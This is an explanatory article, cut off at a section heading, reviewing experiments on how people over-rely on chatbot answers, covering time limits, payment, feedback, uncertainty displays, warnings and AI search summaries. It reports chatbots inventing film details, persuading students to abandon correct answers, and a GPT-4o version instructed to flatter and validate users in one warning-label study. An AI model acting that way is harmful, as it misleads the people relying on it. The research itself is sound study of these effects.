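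The results of independent tests from 2026 vary widely with the questions asked. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes reliable answers to many of the questions but recurring problems with outdated facts and with rules that differ between parts of the UK. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. DeepSeek, for example, still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

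Error rates were much higher in two tests on narrower subjects. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the startup Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the result depends partly on how good that model is. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports a study in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly 57 percent of the time.

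There is therefore no single error rate to compare with the Wharton result. For everyday questions, the 2025 figures suggest an error rate of about 5 to 20 percent, depending on the model, and the newest models may well be below that range. On specialised or fast-changing subjects, the rate can be several times higher. A chatbot that answers 43 percent of financial questions correctly would be above the break-even point for the puzzles, but it may not be useful for finance, where the break-even point depends on how well people would do without it.

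How often people end up with a wrong answer depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. In the first Wharton experiment, half the chatbot's answers were wrong and people followed 79.8 percent of those, so they took a wrong answer from about 40 of every 100 consultations. If they followed real errors just as readily, the number would be about 16 with GPT-4o's error rate in ordinary use and about 4 with the GPT-5 reasoning model's.

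## The follow-up experiments: a time limit, then payment and feedback

Participants in the first experiment could take as long as they liked and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Shaw and Nave changed these conditions in two further experiments. In the second, they gave half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle and expected the time limit to make them rely on the chatbot more. In the third, they paid half the participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right, expecting them to rely on the chatbot less.

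In both follow-up experiments, the baseline came from the one puzzle each person did without a chat window. It is therefore less precise than the baseline in the first experiment, where 121 people did all seven puzzles alone.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment had 485 participants, 138 of them in the university laboratory and 347 on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. A countdown ran on the screen for 228 of them, and the other 257 had no time limit.

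| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Participant consulted the chatbot, when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Participant followed a correct answer | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Participant followed a wrong answer | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct on the unaided puzzle | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with a chat window | 51.9% | 38.9% |

People with the countdown consulted the chatbot no more often than people without one and followed its wrong answers about as often, but they followed its correct answers less often. Rushed participants appeared to accept wrong answers slightly more readily than right ones, but the time limit's effect did not differ significantly between trials with wrong answers and trials with correct ones (odds ratio 0.61, confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10).

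The time limit lowered accuracy by 14 points on the unaided puzzle and 13 points on the others. A chatbot that was right half the time helped about as much with the limit as without it, raising people's scores by about 6 points and 5 points respectively.

Time pressure had a clearer effect on whether people who rejected a wrong answer went on to solve the puzzle. Shaw and Nave looked at the trials on which someone consulted the faulty chatbot. Under the time limit, participants accepted the wrong answer in 80.0 percent of these trials, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 6.2 percent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8 percent. Under ordinary conditions, the shares were roughly 76, 18 and 6 percent. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about 4 points, while successful rejections fell by two thirds. Someone who starts to doubt an answer after 20 seconds has little time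 left to find a better one.

This also explains a more dramatic-sounding result from Shaw and Nave, who report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of cognitive surrender (odds ratio 3.19). The ratio compares surrender only with successful rejections, leaving out failed ones. Its confidence interval is also very wide, from 1.03 to 9.88.

### Timeouts and self-selected groups

Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if the participant had not answered within 30 seconds. Earlier researchers had done the same, but the rule is a particular problem here because participants who consulted the chatbot had to type a question, wait, read the reply and enter an answer. Someone who had read the correct answer but was still typing at 30 seconds would be marked wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore combines worse reasoning with unfinished answers, and the published percentages do not separate the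 two. Some of the failed rejections may also have been unanswered puzzles.

A second difficulty is that participants sorted themselves into the groups that Shaw and Nave used for much of their analysis. They compared the 170 Independents with the 315 "AI-Users", who opened the chat at least twice. AI-Users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so the chatbot may not explain every difference between the groups. The countdown could also have changed who belonged to which group, for instance if some people decided that typing a question would take too long. Rushed and unrushed AI-Users would then have differed in more than the time they were given.

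The title of this part of the paper says that AI "buffers" the effects of time pressure, a claim that depends heavily on these groups. Under the time limit, accuracy among Independents fell from 51.5 to 34.0 percent. Among AI-Users with a correct chatbot, it fell about half as many points, from 80.0 to 71.3 percent, and among those with a faulty chatbot, from 20.4 to 12.1 percent.

A smaller drop in points does not necessarily mean that a correct chatbot protected people from time pressure. AI-Users with a correct chatbot had 7.98 times the baseline odds of solving a puzzle without the time limit and 7.94 times with it, so their advantage barely changed. When Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments and counted everyone, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both on unaided puzzles and on those where the chatbot was correct. Rushed AI-Users with a correct chatbot still easily outscored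 people who had unlimited time and no chatbot, but correct answers seem to have helped people in a hurry about as much as anyone else.

The AI-Users' scores also indicate that the table's follow rates for correct answers in this experiment are probably too low. Anyone who consults the chatbot on an accurate trial and then submits a different answer must be wrong, so accuracy on the trials where people consulted it should equal the follow rate, which was 67.4 percent under the time limit. Yet rushed AI-Users, who did nearly all the consulting, were right on 71.3 percent of all their accurate trials, including the roughly one quarter on which they didn't open the chat. For both figures to be correct, they would have had to solve about 80 percent of those remaining puzzles alone, when the whole group scored 32.6 percent on the unaided puzzle. The apparent fall in the follow rate from 80.3 to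 67.4 percent therefore deserves little weight.

### Paying people and marking their answers

For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people on Prolific and removed the time limit. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and the screen told them "correct" or "incorrect" as soon as they submitted it. The other group received neither. (The paper puts 238 people in the first group and 212 in the second, but its counts of unaided trials suggest that the numbers are the wrong way round.)

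Although the incentive was small, at most $1.40 plus the lottery, the treated group overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the untreated group. The treated group also rejected fewer of its correct answers, 7.8 percent compared with 12.4 percent.

The combination matters because people can reject more wrong answers by rejecting more answers of every kind. The treated participants became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. In the untreated group, the override rates for wrong and correct answers did not differ reliably in the statistical model. When treated participants overrode a wrong answer, they gave the correct one nearly nine times in ten, compared with about three times in ten under the time limit.

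Participants who had money at stake and were shown their mistakes still followed 57.7 percent of the wrong answers they received. Wharton Executive Education presents the improvement to managers as the optimistic finding in the data, which is fair, but the remaining rate is high.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer before receiving feedback on it. Their ratings averaged 82.2 out of 100 when a chat window was available and 77.5 when it was not. They solved 74.4 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 37.7 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not differ detectably between the two. These results support the claim, which the first experiment could not establish, that access to the chatbot raises confidence even on puzzles it gets wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22 percent greater odds that the answer was correct.

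### A higher break-even point

Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 30.7 to 45.5 percent on trials where the chatbot was wrong, and from 42.4 to 64.2 percent when people worked without it. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points in the group that received payment and feedback, compared with 11.7 points in the group that did not.

The break-even formula from the first experiment shows what this does to the chatbot's value. It divides the loss on faulty trials by the gap between accurate and faulty trials:

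Without payment and feedback: (42.4 − 30.7) / (68.5 − 30.7) = 11.7 / 37.8 ≈ 31 percent

With payment and feedback: (64.2 − 45.5) / (81.0 − 45.5) = 18.7 / 35.5 ≈ 53 percent

| | Without payment and feedback | With payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the unaided puzzle | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Gain from a correct chatbot | 26.1 points | 16.8 points |
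| Loss from a faulty chatbot | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Break-even point | 31% | 53% |

An untreated participant would benefit from a chatbot that was right on only a third of the puzzles, while a treated participant would need one that was right on more than half. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time. The treated group solved 63.3 percent of the puzzles with it available and 64.2 percent without it. The untreated group solved 49.6 percent with it available, 7 percentage points more than without it.

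People who tried harder, or who had learned that the puzzles were tricky, therefore had less to gain from a chatbot, whether it was poor or good. If the chatbot were right on 90 percent of the puzzles and people used it in the same way, it would raise scores by about 22 points in the untreated group and 13 points in the treated group.

These break-even points are new calculations from the published percentages, and they are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle unaided. Given the published standard errors, the first could be anywhere from about 13 to 49 percent and the second from about 33 to 72 percent. The 22-point difference between them could be due to chance. The rise in unaided accuracy that produces this difference is much better established.

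Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system helps when it is right and "doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Payment and feedback helped people make better use of the chatbot, but it still fell short of that standard, because they would have done better on the faulty trials if they had ignored it.

### Separating payment from feedback

Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback to the same people, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Payment gives people a reason to take more care. Feedback can do that too, but it also shows them whether their answers were right. Someone who copied the chatbot's answer and then saw the word "incorrect" knew that the chatbot had made a mistake, which participants in the first two experiments could only suspect. Feedback was also a warning that an answer that came easily might be wrong, whether it came from the chatbot or from their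 own intuition.

Distrust of the chatbot can explain only part of the improvement. Accuracy also rose by 22 points on a puzzle with no chatbot available, and from 44.7 to 64.6 percent among people who used the chatbot once or never. Greater effort or greater wariness of the puzzles must account for the rest.

An experiment with four groups, receiving payment, feedback, both or neither, would separate the effects of payment and feedback. A simpler test, using the existing data, is to compare answers to the first puzzle of each session, when participants had not yet received feedback and only payment could have influenced them. But if about half of them consulted the chatbot, only around 50 people in each group saw a wrong answer on that puzzle, too few for a precise comparison.

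Jones and colleagues tested feedback without paying for correct answers. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed four questions with a chatbot, learning the correct answer after each, and then discussed a fifth, on which the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95 percent of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 percent if it had been right on two, and 61 percent if it had been wrong on all four. In a second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, the corresponding figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent. A later experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and confirmed that the chatbot's record mattered only when people could see it.

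The students whose chatbot was right half the time are the closest parallel to the Wharton participants. On the first question, 77 percent of those who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer. By the fourth, after feedback, 54 percent did. Feedback alone can therefore reduce reliance within a few questions, and it may well explain much of the Wharton result. It is harder to say whether payment adds anything. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without such feedback in their experiments with film questions, which the next section covers.

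Feedback of this kind is rarely available outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and Jones and colleagues point out that the consequences of financial or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes. A practical remedy would have to work even when the correct answer isn't known.

### Answering first

Shaw and Nave suggest adding confidence scores, signs of uncertainty or explanations to a chatbot's answers, and teaching people when to trust AI. They did not test any of these ideas. Another common suggestion is for people to commit to their own answer before asking the chatbot.

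The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did that. They answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer before they used the chatbot. When students received no feedback, the chatbot still changed their minds on the last question about nine times in ten, even if it had been wrong on every earlier one. The researchers had chosen the question each student felt least sure about, and they estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. In the later experiment, they chose a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. A chatbot with no visible record then persuaded fewer than half of the students.

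Every participant answered first, so these results cannot show whether doing so helps. But a first answer offered little protection against the chatbot's errors when the person was guessing, and people who consult a chatbot because they are stuck are mostly guessing.

The students also resisted a bare answer more often than an argument. For some of them, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line giving an answer and no reasons. Across all the conditions, students changed 17 percent of their confident, correct answers to wrong ones after seeing this hint, compared with 42 percent after a conversation. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer persuasively, even though explanations are supposed to help people check answers. The Wharton chatbot gave a short rationale, which is more explanation than the hint but less than a conversation.

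Asking people for a first answer lets researchers identify the cases where their initial decision differed from the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept the advice in those cases only. The Wharton data do not allow this.

### Showing how uncertain the chatbot is

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether signs of uncertainty make people check more. They asked 192 people, none of them in medical jobs, eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of the responses were wrong. Participants could follow links in the response or search the web before deciding.

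The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw only the response. Another also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole response. A third saw a diagram that split the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades where the model's uncertainty about its word choice was higher.

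None of the displays improved accuracy. People without any uncertainty information answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 61.7 percent for those with the bar, 64.6 percent with the diagram and 64.8 percent with the shaded words. The shading made people agree with the chatbot more often, on 73.0 percent of questions instead of 67.4 percent.

A different drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it checked the responses less. They clicked on links for 31.8 percent of the questions and searched the web for 24.7 percent, compared with 55.7 percent and 34.2 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also reported less confidence in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge a response's reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be an advantage if the scores were accurate, but language models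 are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately did not select responses for the quality of their uncertainty scores.

For this reason, the experiment is a fair test of displays that a company could build with common methods, but a weaker test of the general idea. Scores that reliably rose when the chatbot was wrong might have helped. The questions were also very hard for lay people. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, yet got only half the answers right.

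### Warnings and lessons

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also received instructions warning that the adviser might not always be correct and telling them to think critically. On the last question, a chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded 89 percent of them when they had no feedback.

A much larger experiment tested warnings directly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chat page with no banner, a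 banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, a banner adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or a banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

Simply stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

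Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence that warnings don't reduce its influence is a little weaker than this suggests. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. The two stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, with confidence intervals reaching 0.19 and 0.20, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a small, worthwhile one.

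Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behavior in students. Without feedback, the students judged that the always-wrong chatbot was wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally on the last question.

Teaching people about chatbots takes longer than showing them a banner, and it may have an unwanted side effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text to read before they solved eight maths puzzles. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other spent about four minutes on average reading a longer text that also explained how the system works, where it fails and how to use it well. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT recommendation, which was correct for four of the puzzles and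 wrong for the other four.

Students who had read the longer text adopted 48.7 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9 percent in the other group. With only 36 students in total, this effect is very uncertain, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. They also ignored 36.8 percent of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1 percent in the other group. This difference was larger and statistically significant.

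Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments with short texts had more success. In one of them, by Chiang and Yin in 2021, people read that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. With a warning that specific, people know when to be careful. The Estonian students were taught about ChatGPT's limits in general, which gave them a reason to doubt it but no way to know which of its eight answers were wrong. They seem to have become more suspicious of its good advice without getting much better at spotting the bad advice.

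## Film questions the chatbot could not answer

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's answers were right or wrong, but not whether people would sometimes have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied that choice, which they call judgment suspension, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They released the results in July 2026. Participants received difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

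The studies also obtained their wrong answers differently. Shaw and Nave instructed the Wharton chatbot to make mistakes, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions that a language model would get wrong by itself.

### Six questions and a weak model

Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films. The questions included which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, what hairstyle Agatha has in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and what color the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers expected that text on the web would mostly lack such details and that a model trained on it would therefore make up answers.

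The model, Step 3.5 Flash from the company StepFun, was wrong almost every time. When asked about the pirate ship on different occasions, it named a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The researchers would have accepted a monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird.

In Study 1a, the first experiment, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10 percent of requests. From Study 1b onward, the researchers avoided this problem by saving three of the model's answers to each question and showing one at random. Two of the 18 saved answers contained something the researchers would mark as correct (a white football shirt and a green turtle), so someone who copied every answer would have been right about 11 percent of the time.

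Stronger models did better on the same questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed the question about Monica's car but often got the others right.

### How often people declined

Two authors classified the responses by hand. They counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as judgment suspension, and hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers.

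| | People | How the AI's answer appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 314 | On request, live | 35.7% | 6.4% |
| Study 1b | 310 | On request, saved | 43.6% | 2.6% |
| Study 2, unpaid | 812 in Study 2 | On request, saved | 17.3% | 1.4% |
| Study 2, paid | | | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 843 in Study 3 | On request, saved | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Study 3, paid | | | 40.7% | 7.8% |
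| Study 4, unpaid | 853 in Study 4 | Automatically, saved | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Study 4, paid | | | 39.3% | 7.1% |

People with AI available almost never declined to answer in any of the experiments, so the size of the fall depends on how often people declined without it, which varied from 17 to 44 percent. That rate was lowest in Study 2, the only experiment that asked for a confidence rating after each question. The researchers suspected that asking for ratings encouraged people to guess, so they stopped doing so in Study 3, and the rate among unpaid participants without AI rose to 32 percent.

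People naturally decline to answer less often when a chatbot gives them something to go on. The drop in declined questions shows that they treated the chatbot's answers as information. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how the answers affected their accuracy and what they believed about the chatbot.

### Fewer correct answers

In the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 percent for people with AI. The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the chatbot must have led some of them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

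Marcoccia and colleagues describe these as answers that people "knew, or could have reached". Some may have been lucky guesses, because the researchers marked generously, accepting "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle. A participant who had never seen either film could easily have guessed "a car" and "green". After reading that Monica drives an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio and that the turtle is yellow with black patterns, the same person might have given two wrong answers. That person would have lost accuracy without abandoning any knowledge. The published figures do not separate guesses from memories.

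This also makes the film questions different from the Wharton puzzles, where the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tended to give anyway. Few people would think of a crocodile on a pirate ship unprompted, so a participant who gave that answer probably got it from the chatbot.

### Higher confidence

Study 2 measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. Among those paid for accuracy, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, nearly double. This difference probably explains why the paper's abstract says confidence nearly doubled while its discussion gives a factor of about two and a half.

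If we read the ratings as estimated chances of being right, the unpaid participants without AI rated themselves very close to their actual score of 27.6 percent. Those with AI answered 10.0 percent of the questions correctly and overestimated themselves by about 66 points, compared with about 26 points in the first Wharton experiment.

Press coverage has misleadingly combined results from different groups of people. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports together that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 percent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. The first change is from Study 1b, the second combines Studies 2 to 4, and the third is from Study 2, where unpaid participants without AI declined to answer only 17 percent of the time.

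Advice can also raise confidence when it is mostly good. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a dinner party. They gave some of them, chosen at random, a plan written by GPT-4 with one important step deleted. Seeing the plan made people more confident in the AI and in themselves, and those who relied on it tended to miss the deleted step.

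The rise in confidence helps explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) divided the decision to answer a question into two steps. A person first judges how likely an answer is to be right (monitoring), then decides whether that is likely enough to give it (control). Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold people use in the control step.

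The confidence figures fit a simpler explanation, in which people feel surer but keep the same threshold for answering. Someone who is 76 percent sure will answer more often than someone who is 30 percent sure, even if both have the same threshold. If AI lowered the threshold, people with AI would answer at confidence levels at which people without it decline. The paper does not report that comparison, although participants rated their confidence in every answer and the data are public. It lists several possible mechanisms and leaves the choice between them to later research.

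### Paying for correct answers

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. They were told the rule once at the start of Study 2, but were reminded of it with every question in Studies 3 and 4.

The researchers predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but would have less effect when AI was available. In Study 2, payment had no detectable effect on how often people declined. In Study 3, it raised the rate from 31.7 to 40.7 percent without AI and from 1.7 to 7.8 percent with it, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

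Payment multiplied the odds of declining by about five among participants with AI and by about one and a half among those without it. So the result does not mean that people with a chatbot ignored the penalty, but even when paid, they declined only about a fifth as often as paid participants without one.

Payment had a more consistent effect on accuracy:

| Correct answers | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
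|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Study 3 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Study 4 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

With AI, paid participants did better in all three experiments. Without it, they did better only in Study 2. (One sentence in the paper's Study 4 results has payment raising accuracy when advice was "unavailable", but the paper's own data show the opposite.)

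Paid participants also consulted the chatbot less. Requests fell from an average of 5.44 out of six questions to 4.93 in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Shaw and Nave had combined payment with feedback, so the effect of payment alone was unclear. The film experiments suggest that payment alone can reduce reliance on a chatbot, at least when there is a penalty for wrong answers, which the Wharton study did not have. The reduction was modest, and paid participants still consulted the chatbot on more than three quarters of the questions.

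### Answers that appear unasked

Study 4 repeated Study 3, except that the chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Unpaid participants who saw it declined to answer 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent of the time for those who did not. A chatbot's answer can therefore make people less likely to decline even when they did not choose to consult it.

Study 4 also helps explain how payment improves accuracy. In Studies 2 and 3, paid participants could do better by asking the chatbot less often. In Study 4, participants could not avoid seeing its answers, but payment still raised accuracy from 7.2 to 14.3 percent, so paid participants must have rejected more of those answers.

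Even so, accuracy in the unpaid group fell from 27.1 to 7.2 percent when the chatbot's answers appeared, a loss of nearly three quarters of the correct answers people would have given alone. The true share is probably higher, since some of the remaining correct answers would have come from the chatbot's two acceptable suggestions.

Search engines are the most familiar place where people see AI answers they did not request. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited 55,393 Google searches from March and April 2026 and found AI answers on 13.7 percent of all queries and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

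In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such an answer is wrong. They asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and let them search the web. One group saw ordinary search results. Another saw similar results below an AI overview that the researchers had set up to be wrong. In the first group, 65.9 percent of answers were correct, compared with 43.2 percent in the second.

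Confidence did not rise in the medical experiment, averaging 5.33 out of 7 without the overview and 5.27 with it. The most likely reason for the difference from the film study is that everyone in the medical experiment had search results to draw on. In the film study, Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had an answer in front of them with people who might have had only their memory, so part of the jump in confidence may reflect having any source at all.

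The overview also made people less likely to open any pages. In the group with the overview, 64.2 percent opened at least one, compared with 85.2 percent in the group with ordinary results. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a page were right 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for those who did not, though more careful people may have been more likely to open one.

Unrequested summaries can influence opinions as well as factual answers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none did.

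### What the wrong answers cost

The payment rule in the film experiments makes it possible to put a price on following the chatbot. In Study 2, paid participants with AI answered 17.3 percent of the questions correctly and declined 1.8 percent, which leaves 80.9 percent wrong. Those without AI answered 33.4 percent correctly and declined 21.1 percent, which leaves 45.5 percent wrong. Their average earnings per question, which the paper does not report, were:

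With AI: 10 × 0.173 − 10 × 0.809 ≈ −6.4 cents

Without AI: 10 × 0.334 − 10 × 0.455 ≈ −1.2 cents

That is a loss of about 38 cents over six questions with the chatbot and 7 cents without it. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. By the same calculation, participants with AI lost 6.0 cents per question in Study 3 and 6.4 cents in Study 4, while those without it lost about 0.6 cents in both studies.

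The extra loss came from wrong answers replacing both "I don't know" and correct answers. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer costs 10 cents, while replacing a correct answer with a wrong one costs 20, because the person misses the reward and also pays the penalty. In Study 2, wrong answers that replaced correct ones accounted for about 3.2 cents of the 5.2-cent difference between the groups. In Studies 3 and 4, where people without AI said "I don't know" more often, wrong answers that replaced "I don't know" accounted for somewhat more of the loss than those that replaced correct answers.

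The rule also determines when answering makes sense. If a person's chance of being right is *p*, the expected earnings from answering are

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above one half. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Someone with a 73.5 percent chance of being right would expect to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so most of these participants were acting sensibly given how sure they felt, although they were wrong to feel so sure.

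People without AI followed the rule less closely. Their confidence averaged 37.7, yet they answered 79 percent of the questions. Even if their confidence was zero every time they said "I don't know", it would average only about 48 on the questions they did answer, just below the level at which answering is worthwhile. A cautious player would have declined more often than they did, so their rate of declining is not an ideal against which to judge people who used the chatbot.

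### Whether the trust was sensible

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in judgment suspension cannot be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the tool was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but whether it is sensible to rely on something depends on what a person knows at the time. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they never learned the model's name.

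Their knowledge of AI from elsewhere could have justified a good deal of trust. At the request of *The New York Times*, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from a standard set of short factual questions. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, the answers were right 91 percent of the time in February 2026. Google called the analysis flawed because the question set contained mistakes. Someone who expected the film chatbot to be right 91 percent of the time would expect to gain about 8 cents per copied answer. The chatbot was actually right about 11 percent of the time, so copying every answer would have lost an average of nearly 8 cents per answer.

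This does not mean the participants' trust was well judged. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models (UC Irvine, 2025). A careful participant with some understanding of how these models learn might also have wondered how a chatbot would know the color of a cartoon turtle, since hardly anyone writes such things down.

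The answers contained a few clues that they were wrong. One answer listed Monica Bellucci in the role of Monica, which Paola Cortellesi played. But only people who knew the film, and so needed the chatbot least, could have noticed the error.

Paid participants asked the chatbot for fewer answers in Studies 2 and 3 and rejected more of them in Study 4. This is Marcoccia and colleagues' best evidence against sensible delegation, because a person who considers the chatbot the best available source has no reason to consult it less when accuracy starts to matter. They conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgment, but not their ability to do so. At least some of the unpaid participants, then, probably copied the answer because it was convenient.

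Another possible explanation is that money prompted some participants to open a search engine or a better chatbot, which would have reduced requests and raised accuracy without changing how they judged the answers on the screen. The researchers did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Participants may also have taken the penalty as a hint that the questions were harder than they looked.

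Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually combine human advice with their own view. But the experiments had no group with a human adviser, and a participant who remembers a green turtle and reads that it is yellow cannot combine the two answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they used only one kind of question and small sums of money. They expect the effect to appear whenever an AI gives a fluent answer, whatever the subject. But a person cannot work out the color of a football shirt by thinking harder, as they can with a puzzle about a bat and a ball, so scrutiny may help more with questions that people can reason through.

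Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the chatbot is usually right, and this is the most important limit for the argument about delegation. An experiment could tell participants how accurate the chatbot had been on similar questions and vary that figure. If people still answered when they knew the chatbot was right only one time in ten, sensible delegation could not explain their behavior.

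If the chatbot had declined to answer these questions, people would have had no wrong answers to copy. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it on some randomly chosen decisions. People who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so people in the second group could benefit less from a chatbot's good answers if it sometimes admits ignorance.

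## Investment advice from an AI that people said they did not want

Neither the Wharton study nor the film experiments included human advisers, so they do not show whether people follow an AI more readily than they would follow a person. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared AI and human advice in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human, but AI advice changed their decisions about as much as human advice did.

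The study appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, and the university announced it in November 2026 under the title "Dislike of AI Doesn't Deter Its Influence". *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 conference poster by Musso and Kappes, had already presented two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. The detailed figures below come from these two experiments, which are probably among the three in the published study.

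### Advice in the middle of a decision

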